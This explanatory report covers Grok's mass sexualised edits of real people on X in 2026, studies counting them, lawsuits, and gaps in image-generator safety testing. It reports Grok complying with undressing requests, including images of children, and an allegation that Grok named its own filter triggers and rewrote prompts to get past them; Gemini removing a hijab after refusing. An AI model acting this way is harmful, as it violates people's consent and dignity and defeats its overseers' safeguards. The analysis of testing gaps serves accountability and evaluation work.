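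In December xAI made editing much easier. Musk announced that X users could alter any posted image with one click, and use rose sharply on 29 December, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Users could also tag Grok in a reply to someone's photograph, and Grok would post the altered version publicly in the same thread. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* (Gold, 2026) cites a finding by the detection company Copyleaks that the trend may have begun with adult performers who wanted sexualised pictures of themselves to advertise themselves. Others almost immediately asked for similar pictures of women who hadn't consented.

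On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise. The Center's total, which starts two days earlier, is 4.6 million. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted at most about 220,000 images on 29 and 30 December together, and then nearly 500,000 a day. Most of the growth would then have come after Musk's posts, although a trend spreading from user to user might also have taken two days to get going.

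### An apology from the chatbot

The first apology came from Grok's account, which on 28 December expressed regret for a sexualised picture of two young girls. A few days later the account posted "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. On 1 January an xAI employee thanked a user who had complained about the lack of protection for children, and said the team was looking into it. The employee's reply is better evidence of what the company knew than the posts on Grok's account, because a chatbot writes those posts and Grok had made unreliable statements about itself before.

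xAI's initial response to the criticism was that "legacy media lies", according to Salvaggio (2026). On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X's safety team repeated this the next day. Indicator noted that the team's statement focused on child sexual abuse material, even though many countries also ban sexual images of adults made without their consent.

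On 9 January (8 January according to the Times), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It complained that X was making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

X announced broader restrictions on 14 January. In a statement that PBS read on air, it said the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world, even for paying users. X also said it would block new pictures of real people in such clothing where the law forbade them, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

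Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also reported that the app and website still made sexual pictures in private. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users of the app could still make the kind of picture X had just restricted. The separate app's pictures were often worse even before the restrictions. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority, but it doesn't explain in its brief how it chose them, so they may not be typical.

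### What the studies counted

AI Forensics published *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) in the first days of January, before the analyses by the Times and the Center. The studies differ in their dates and in what they counted as sexualised.

| Study | Dates of the images | Images examined | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, collected without regard to content | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53 per cent |
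| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random from 4.6 million | Realistic pictures of people in sexual situations or revealing clothing, including swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65 per cent |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexual images of women | At least 41 per cent |

The Times's lower figure, 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, is deliberately conservative and leaves out men. Its reporters used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by eye. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, used a different method and got a much higher share of 85 per cent, according to TechSpot. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that she counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours.

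The Center's estimate of three million comes from 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. With a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would shift the 65 per cent by less than one percentage point in either direction. The classifier is a larger source of doubt. The Center reports that it had an F1 score of 95 per cent, which doesn't show whether it flagged too many images or too few. If $P$ is its precision and $R$ its recall, then

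$$\text{true number} = \text{number flagged} \times \frac{P}{R}$$

An F1 of 0.95 allows $P/R$ to be anywhere from about 0.90 to 1.11. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 59 to 72 per cent, or 2.7 to 3.3 million images, assuming that the classifier's F1 of 0.95 holds for this sample.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives the widely quoted estimate of 23,338. Because it is based on only 101 images, this estimate is more uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Staff reviewed the images by eye and counted only people who were clearly under 18, so the count may leave out children whose age was unclear, as well as images the AI-assisted search missed. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts.

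Some people have claimed more than this estimate supports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,338 is the middle of a range, not its minimum, and the Center didn't assess whether the images were illegal. Its definition of a sexualised image includes children in swimwear, so the estimate doesn't contradict Musk's statement that he knew of no "naked underage images", although an image of a child can be sexualised and harmful without nudity.

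Bouchaud's numbers are less suitable for extrapolation because the 20,000 images weren't a random sample and came from only 8,500 users, and the report warns against generalising from them. It used Google's Gemini to label people's age and clothing. A hand check of 100 images supported the main proportions, though a check of that size could miss an error of several percentage points. Two per cent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing. A manual search of that group found 30 images of girls or young women, some very young, in minimal attire. That is 0.15 per cent of the collection, compared with 0.5 per cent in the Center's sample, which covers more of the surge and uses a different definition.

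None of the studies could measure consent. The Center had neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so it couldn't tell an edited photo of a real person from an image of an invented one, or a performer's advertisement from abuse. Bouchaud had users' messages and found that 97.5 per cent of the replies that tagged Grok were to someone else's post. But that figure covers every kind of message, and only about a quarter asked for images. People who ask Grok to check a fact also usually reply to someone else's post. (AI Forensics' later brief wrongly describes all 50,000 messages as image requests.)

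Still, many of the edits probably lacked consent. The requests often referred to a woman in the third person and mentioned her clothing, which suggests that she wasn't the one asking. Only 6 per cent of the images in Bouchaud's collection showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people affected were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Women also objected publicly when they found the pictures. Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that this could happen even to people with no X account, because anyone can post a photograph of them.

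### Why Grok complied

A generator can't reliably produce sexual pictures unless its model has learned to draw them, and xAI chose to train Grok to do so. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI originally advised staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 the company had changed that practice, and one worker learned that it was now fine to label AI-made nudes. It also asked employees who trained Grok to sign a waiver about exposure to sexual and disturbing content. OpenAI, by contrast, had filtered sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data in 2022. Without such filtering, xAI depended much more on checking requests and finished pictures.

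Those checks didn't stop people from sexualising photographs of real people. AI Forensics reports that simple, direct requests worked, so users didn't need to trick the system. X's existing defences were little help because X usually found child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, a method that can't recognise a picture Grok has just made.

Software can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. A developer can avoid this problem by refusing all sexualised edits of real people, as X eventually did on the Grok account. X could also have used a narrower rule, because it knows which account posted a photograph and which account is requesting the edit. Allowing revealing edits only when the two accounts matched would have blocked strangers in the replies while still letting performers alter their own pictures. Some abuse would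 have got through, since people also post photographs of others.

The speed of the improvement suggests that xAI could have acted earlier. By 13 or 14 January, fewer than 10 per cent of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire, down from about half at the turn of the year. The restriction to paying users may explain part of the fall, because it changed who made the requests. But xAI didn't need a new model or months of research to reduce the problem on X.

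The safeguards xAI added seem to have been inconsistent. Virginia's investigators say that Grok blocked some edits, then carried out nearly the same instructions when they were reworded. When the investigators asked why it had refused, Grok identified the words that had triggered the filter and wrote a replacement prompt, which it then followed. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they would make sense if the filter looked for particular words and the language model had no matching instruction.

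X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told the Washington Post. The teams also struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

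Other former staff have given similar accounts. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI and says it fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Another report, in The Decoder, cites a former employee who told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That is an exaggeration, since xAI did have a safety team, and Kim's account is one side of a legal dispute. The outlets may also share some anonymous sources. Still, the reports together make it unlikely that the edits surprised xAI.

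Building the tool into X made the harm much greater. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Washington Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services. Someone using an ordinary "nudifying" site has to find the site, upload a photograph and distribute the result. On X the photograph was already there, the request took a few seconds, and Grok published the picture where the victim and her followers would see it. Each public reply also showed other users what Grok would generate.

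Distribution can't explain why Grok made the edits, because it had been making them since the spring. The most direct cause is the missing check. xAI could have prevented most of this harm by refusing to sexualise pictures of real people, while keeping both the "spicy" mode for imaginary people and the edit button for holiday photographs. The small safety team may help explain why nobody added the check, but staff had raised the problem, so the people who decided what to do about the warnings are more to blame than the shortage of testers.

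### Did xAI want these pictures?

Virginia's complaint claims that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. AI Forensics also wrote that the system had worked as intended. The company says sexual content involving minors and nonconsensual explicit images of real people have "no place on X or in Grok".

xAI's published rules support the company on some of the pictures. Before the surge, its acceptable use policy already banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people. X also suspended some accounts and removed images. Nobody has produced evidence that xAI wanted Grok to sexualise children, and doing so exposed it to serious legal risk. By its written standard, those pictures were a failure.

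Edits that put adult women in bikinis are harder to call unintended. A bikini isn't obviously pornographic, so the old rules may have allowed such edits, and Musk promoted them by posting bikini pictures of himself and others. X's ban on revealing clothing in January looks more like a policy change than a fix. Before the ban, these edits probably conflicted with what much of the public expected of Grok, but not with what xAI intended.

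The company's conduct also makes its published rules weak evidence of its priorities. If the worker's estimate is roughly right, Grok complied with nine in ten requests to undress people for more than half a year, and the company didn't enforce its rules in that time. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, though, and doesn't distinguish explicit nudity from milder edits.

Musk's role is similarly hard to settle. One source told Gold that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory messages about Grok's users and features that he posted or reshared between 7 and 8 January. This evidence is consistent with a company that valued attention more than it feared misuse, but it doesn't establish that anyone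 planned the abuse to get attention.

Musk also suggested that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes cause unexpected results. This doesn't fit the plain requests of early January, but it may better explain later cases, when users had to get round restrictions X had added. In November 2026 X's safety team again said that people had made the material by deliberately breaking its terms. But IBTimes UK reports that when Reuters tested Grok in February, Grok still produced sexualised images after being told that the people pictured hadn't consented, so deliberate evasion doesn't seem to explain those results.

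### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted quickly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that France opened an investigation on 2 January and that India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance and report back. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission in late January.

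In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

Ofcom's investigation entered the phase that would decide whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content on 14 October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reported. By then, xAI, which SpaceX had bought in February, had stopped British users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornography, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). This response to the pressure closed some of the gap that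 X's January rules had left, but only in the UK.

Courts also have to decide who is responsible for a picture that a user requests and a company's model makes. xAI's terms assign responsibility to users, and in July the company sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was also facing lawsuits from plaintiffs who argued that the company was responsible. Users and the company can both bear some responsibility, because a user chooses the victim but only the developer can change what Grok does for everyone else.

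The British MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her that she says Grok's users created. The company denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated material can't breach a person's right to privacy. If a court accepts this, a "made with AI" label could protect a developer even when the picture humiliates someone. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs alleged in November that Grok had made naked images from photographs taken of them as children.

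American states then brought their own cases. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, alleging weak safeguards and misleading claims about what Grok would block. Virginia wants the companies to give up any profits from the practices and pay a penalty for every wilful violation it can prove. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that New Mexico had sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff. If these cases go to trial, they could reveal internal messages showing what managers knew and decided, which would be better evidence of intent than anything published so far.

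In the European Union, a ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December, while the Commission's investigation of X was still undecided. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of new features. According to AI Forensics, X's risk reports discussed generative AI but did not mention Grok by name. Enforcing the Act would have been enough to address that omission. But in January the Act didn't cover Grok's separate website and app, where users could make the most explicit pictures, so even a quick ruling against X would not have applied to them.

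## 2026: What image generators are tested for and what the tests miss

Developers test image generators before launch, and some publish the results in a system card, which Google calls a model card. OpenAI's newest cards report how often users who want a prohibited image can get one, while Google's show how much people like the images. Neither company's image cards report how often a request for a doctor, with no gender specified, produces a man, or whether the people in an image of a medieval English court are historically accurate.

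### What the cards report

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published on 8 September 2026, covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. Staff wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break OpenAI's rules, ran them through the whole product, and recorded whether the result was safe, blocked, or unsafe and shown to the user. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.09 per cent of the prompts and Flare for 1.41 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0.

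None of Sunburst's reductions in unsafe pictures was statistically significant in OpenAI's own tests, so they could be due to chance. In the sexual category, for example, the rate fell from 2.07 per cent to 0.52. OpenAI gave no counts, but these percentages are consistent with four failures by the old product and one by Sunburst on a set of 193 prompts. Sunburst's perfect score on extremism appears to come from only 39 prompts, and a generator with a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent could pass all 39.

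The scoring also can't detect over-refusal. OpenAI counts a blocked prompt as a success, and every prompt in the set asks for something forbidden, so a product that refused all requests would get a perfect score. In 2023 OpenAI published how often its classifier for racy images flagged acceptable ones, but the new card has no such figure.

Google's model cards mostly report quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is the February card for Nano Banana 2. People compared pictures from two generators side by side, and Google turned their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Google advertises the model as suitable for "historically accurate scenes", but the only factuality score is for infographics. The model scored 1,114 when it could reason and search the web, and 1,074 when it couldn't. A 40-point gap means winning about 56 per cent of comparisons,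 so reasoning and searching help a little with infographics. The score doesn't measure whether the model draws the right people in a historical scene, such as the constitutional convention of 1787.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the June card for a cheaper model, repeats the claim about historical scenes. It lists factuality among the things Google tested but gives no score for it, and names it as one of the model's remaining weaknesses. The only diversity testing it mentions is for the variety of styles in pictures that aren't meant to look natural.

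| Product and card | Stereotypes | Historical accuracy | Over-refusal | Edits of real people | Unrequested disturbing content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 (September 2026) | None | None | None | No separate figure; part of a mixed category with 1.64 per cent unsafe for Sunburst and 1.53 for Flare | None |
| Google, Nano Banana 2 (February 2026) | None | Infographics only | None for pictures | None | None |
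| Google, Flash-Lite Image (June 2026) | None | Listed, no score | None for pictures | None | None |
| Google, Nano Banana 2.1 (October 2026) | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| xAI, Grok Imagine | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Meta's image generator | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |

"None" means that the card reports no such test, though the company may have run one without publishing it. "Not seen" leaves open whether a card exists or what it contains. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Nano Banana 2.1, dated 6 October. Finance.ua's short news article on that card, *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1*, mentions better text, more consistent characters and continuing trouble positioning objects. It doesn't mention safety tests, but a short article could easily leave them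 out.

OpenAI's mixed category combines compromising depictions of real people with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get round the safeguards. It has no separate figure for real people, which readers would want after the events on X in January. OpenAI describes a check that analyzes an uploaded photograph and the request together to detect malicious edits, but doesn't report how often it works. Grok seems to have lacked this kind of check.

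Suitable tests already exist, so a lack of tests doesn't justify the empty cells. DoFaiR scores historical scenes, and DivBench penalises both missing and misplaced variety. Running DivBench as its designers did takes 6,000 images, fewer than the 6,944 that OpenAI generated to test one mode of Images 2.0.

The cards also show that developers will design unusual tests for risks they take seriously. To test Images 2.5 for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking, OpenAI instructed it to write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, then graded the answer. Testing for demographic bias by counting who appears as a doctor in generated pictures would have been easier.

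### Requests that break no rule

OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent what people normally ask for. Such prompts are reasonable for testing how well safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them, but they don't measure the harm a generator can do in response to ordinary requests.

In June 2026 ChatGPT reportedly produced frightening pictures when people asked it to restore photographs they hadn't supplied. A request to restore a family photograph is innocent, so it wouldn't belong in a set of prompts written to break the rules. Without a photograph, the request doesn't specify what the picture should show, so the model may have invented a damaged old portrait, and damage to a face can easily look like an injury. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the product drew a picture instead of asking for the missing file.

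OpenAI's September card doesn't mention the episode or any test with a missing attachment. Staff could run a simple one by removing the photographs from ordinary editing requests and checking how the generator responds.

Testers would have to think of a rare failure before they could test for it, because a random sample is unlikely to include one. If one in a million of the 4 billion or so images that OpenAI's users make each week were horrific in a way the user hadn't requested, users would see about 4,000 of them a week. But a test of 3,112 images, the number OpenAI made for the standard mode of Images 2.0, would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

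In an example from India, Rizwan (2026) reported in *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test* that vague instructions such as "remove the terrorist" led Grok to erase people from images based on their clothing and appearance. If a photograph contains no terrorist, Grok should say so. A test that uses only clear instructions, such as "remove the man on the left", would not show which people Grok treats as terrorists.

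Google already uses real requests in one kind of test. Its staff collect popular uses of older models and try them on a new one to check that quality hasn't dropped. They could also count the people in the same pictures.

### One layer or the whole product

An image product has several safeguards, so a developer who tests only one can badly misjudge the product as a whole. In April, OpenAI published separate figures for the layers of Images 2.0, which show how large that error can be. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable one, whereas the standard mode draws what the user requests.

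| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 (22.0 per cent) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7 per cent) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2 per cent | 47.8 per cent |
| Caught by the check on images | 87.3 per cent | 76.9 per cent |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

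Judging by the checks alone, the thinking mode is much less safe, since three times as large a share of its bad pictures gets past both. Measured from end to end, the two modes are equally safe, because the thinking mode makes so few bad pictures in the first place. (It made so few that OpenAI had to run the prompts again to collect enough.)

Multiplying the miss rates of a product's parts also does not give the miss rate of the whole product. In the standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8 per cent of the bad pictures and the image check missed 12.7 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, 2.9 per cent (0.228 × 0.127) would get past both. The actual figure was 3.9 per cent, because a request that gets past one check is more likely than average to get past the other.

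OpenAI's newer card reports only end-to-end results, which are the ones that matter to users. Google's image cards refer readers to the underlying language models' cards for more detail on safety. The card for Nano Banana 2 refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, where the scores for unjustified refusals, tone and safe responses to pictures concern written answers. A language model can pass such a test and still fail as an image editor, as in KhudaBukhsh's experiment with requests to make people "look gay".

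### Removing a hijab

Around the start of October 2026, the Guardian asked four chatbots to remove a hijab from a picture of a woman. It did so after Julien Odoul, a French politician from the far-right National Rally, posted a picture of a Muslim woman digitally altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds* describes the results and a similar test by its own staff.

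| Request | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the hijab (the Guardian) | Complied | Complied | Refused | Has no image editor; said it would refuse |
| Make the woman look more "Western" (the Guardian) | Not reported | Not reported | Drew her without the hijab | Not reported |
| Remove the hijab (Arab News) | Complied | Complied | Complied | Said it would refuse |
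| Remove a dress (the Guardian) | Refused | Refused | Not reported | Not reported |

The woman in the Guardian's picture was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody but can't show what the products would do with a photograph of a real person. Arab News doesn't say how many times either newspaper tried each request. Claude's answer is weak evidence because Claude only had to say what it would do.

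ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a dress but agreed to remove a hijab. When asked about this, Grok called removing a hijab a fairly simple change to clothing or hair, and ChatGPT said that removing a dress could expose the person's body. These answers suggest a rule about nudity, but chatbots' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, and ChatGPT later conceded that removing a hijab could violate a woman's privacy, dignity or religious boundaries.

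Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, blamed gaps in the guidelines for AI image tools. She said that editing an image to remove a Muslim woman's veil might not clearly break a platform's rules but was still harmful. OpenAI's published test categories fit her explanation, since they cover sexual content, hate, violence and several other subjects but not the removal of religious dress. If no rule forbids the edit, a product that makes it is working as its developer intended and fails only by the expectations of the people it offends.

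A complete ban would have drawbacks too. A woman who no longer wears a hijab might want to edit an old portrait of herself, and a refusal would treat her request as abuse. Gemini's stated reason for refusing, that it lacked the subject's consent, at least identifies what separates her request from an abusive one. But it then removed the hijab when asked to make the woman look "Western". That edit bypassed the refusal and relied on a stereotype, since many women in Western countries wear hijabs.

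Image generators sometimes remove hijabs without being asked. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. The letter isn't a published study, and headshot services may be tuned to restyle everyone's hair, but 22 of 25 is hard to dismiss as a few bad pictures. This failure differs from the Guardian's because a rule against requests to remove hijabs wouldn't prevent it.

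### When the product changes after the test

Gemini refused the Guardian's request and fulfilled a similar one from Arab News. The wording may have differed, or Gemini may give different answers to the same request on different tries. Google may also have changed something between the two requests. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, and any of them would make one day's result an unreliable predictor of the next day's.

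Developers change safeguards frequently, often for good reasons. OpenAI says it continuously improves its safety system and that its results apply only to the models and safeguards it evaluated. Its figures vary even for a single product. In April, about 0.9 per cent of the standard-mode pictures in its test of Images 2.0 were unsafe and got past the checks. In September, when Images 2.0 served as the baseline for its successor, the figure was 1.64 per cent. The prompts may have become harder, the grading may have become stricter, or the safeguards may have changed. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, so the two figures don't establish that safety declined, and figures from different cards shouldn't be compared.

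Replacing the model changes more than adjusting a safeguard does. Nano Banana 2.1 runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Finance.ua, so the tests of written answers from Gemini 3 Flash no longer apply to Google's current product. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that outside testers found some newer generators easier to misuse than their predecessors. Nobody has established the cause. A developer who tests with a fixed set of prompts can miss such a change, because the results show only how the new product handles those prompts.

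### A judge with the same blind spots

People can't inspect every picture in a large test, so developers use another model to judge the pictures. In April OpenAI had an automated grader assess each picture ten times and used the consensus. This works well against random errors. If each judgement had an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, six or more of the ten would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

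Repeating the grading doesn't correct an error that the grader makes every time. A grader that classifies removing a hijab as a change of hairstyle, as Grok did, will rate the edit harmless on every run.

The problem gets worse if the grader resembles the safeguard it is checking, because both can miss the same pictures. Suppose a product makes 1,000 pictures that break the rules and its safeguard misses 100 of them. A perfect grader would report a failure rate of 10 per cent. A grader trained on data similar to the safeguard's might overlook 60 of those 100. It would then count 940 violations, 40 of which got through, and report a failure rate of about 4 per cent.

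OpenAI doesn't say how closely its grader is related to the model that blocks pictures. It acknowledges that automated labels may contain errors, but doesn't report how often people disagreed with them. Having people check a few hundred pictures that both models passed would give a rough estimate of how many violations both miss. The reviewers would need varied backgrounds, since a panel where nobody knows a woman who wears a hijab might miss the same violations as the grader.

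### Who should do the testing

White Circle, whose researchers tested the newer generators, wants testing by independent bodies to be mandatory because it says AI companies shouldn't be the only ones checking themselves. A company that does such testing might profit from that rule, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. The cards partly support the argument, because OpenAI and Google chose what to test and what to publish, and neither included a count of who appears in the pictures.

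The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, also wants image generators to be thoroughly tested before release and to have built-in safeguards. According to Watson, it found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that count as such material under British law, about 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. The total doesn't show which generators made the images. Testing commercial products wouldn't stop anyone from using a model they had downloaded and altered.

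Outsiders are well placed to address several of the gaps. They use the finished product, so they test all its layers together. They can also repeat a test after every update without permission and choose their own judges. The Guardian and Arab News did all this with a handful of requests, but only after the products had launched. They found a difference between hijabs and dresses that neither OpenAI's nor Google's cards mention.

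Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test a product before anyone else has it, when a bad result can still stop the launch. They hold the records of what people actually ask for, which they can't simply share with outsiders. They can examine the parts of the system, as OpenAI did when it studied its 2022 data filter, while outsiders see only the final image. Some tests also involve material that outsiders can't safely or legally handle.

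Internal tests can change a product too. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures that might help a beginner make something dangerous. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be a risk, and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards. OpenAI could ask historians to examine its pictures of the past in the same way.

Google DeepMind says that specialist teams search for weaknesses and that evaluators outside the development team assess safety decisions. This separation is Google's answer to the worry about companies checking themselves, and it protects against developers who are too fond of their own model. It protects less against a deadline or an assumption that the whole company shares, and Brin's complaint about poor testing in 2024 was about Google. Some testers at OpenAI had doubts about the flattering ChatGPT, but being inside the company didn't help them because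 OpenAI had no test for flattery.

Testing by developers and testing by outside bodies can be combined. An outside body could choose the questions and keep some of the prompts secret, so that nobody could tune a model to them. The developer would run the tests on its own system before launch and after each major change, and the outside body would check a sample of the pictures and publish the results. The developer would keep its users' records and its code private, but would no longer decide alone what gets tested.

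## 2022 to 2026: How far competition to release explains the failures

Better tests help only if a company takes the time to run them and acts on the results. Many critics think release pressure prevents this, and they blame it for the failures. Release pressure is the incentive to launch earlier or with fewer limits because competitors have launched or may launch.

To blame release pressure for a particular failure, a critic has to show that a rival's launch, or the fear of one, changed what the company did, and that more time or stricter limits would have prevented the failure. Suppose a company plans eight weeks of tests for an image generator, with historical scenes in the sixth week. A rival launches, managers cut the tests to two weeks, and the released product draws Asian Vikings. Release pressure caused that failure. But if the plan never included historical scenes, the full eight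 weeks of tests would have missed the problem too, so the pressure, though real, wouldn't explain the failure.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety precautions $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, so losing is as bad as a disaster when $e=1$.

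Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of races that the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

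If the result is above 1, they take full precautions.

If two teams with $\mu=1$ and $e=1$ both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its precautions from 1 to 0.9, it wins about 59.5 per cent of the races and succeeds in 90 per cent of those, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both end up at 0.5, where half of all races end in disaster and each team expects 0.25 instead of 0.5. Five teams would end up at 0.2. But with two teams and $e=0.5$, both keep full precautions, because losing to a careful rival is less bad.

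If the two teams in the first example know their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds. Developers of consumer generators can try their rivals' products, so they are closer to this case. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

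Consumer image generators are a poor fit for the assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. There is no single prize, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all have users, and a developer can withdraw a bad feature and try again. Both facts weaken the incentive to cut corners. But much of the harm from a sexualised photograph falls on the person in it, whereas the teams in the model suffer from the disaster themselves, and this difference strengthens the incentive.

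Some later models are closer to a consumer market. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a cost and move more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out who skipped the precautions and refuse to use the product. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 in proportion to their speed, precautions cost 5, and skipping them makes a firm 1.5 times as fast. Two careful firms get 45 each. A firm that skips the precautions gets 60 if nobody finds out and nothing if somebody does, so cutting corners pays only when the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. (This ignores any prize for finishing first.)

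Some image failures are much more likely to be noticed than others. Many people try a new generator on its first day, so somebody will almost certainly notice if it draws a Black Nazi soldier. Far fewer will notice that nearly all the doctors it draws are men. A developer that understood its product would therefore be more tempted to release it with the second failure than with the first. Release pressure could still explain why Google released a generator that drew such soldiers, but probably only if Google didn't expect it to draw them.

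### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google developed an image generator before it faced pressure to release one. Its researchers described Imagen in 2022 but released neither a public demo nor the code, partly because of concerns about bias, according to Associated Press' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. OpenAI's DALL·E got the public's attention instead. Fortune (2023) reported that Zoubin Ghahramani, a research leader at Google, called this "a little bit annoying" because Google had also developed much of the technology.

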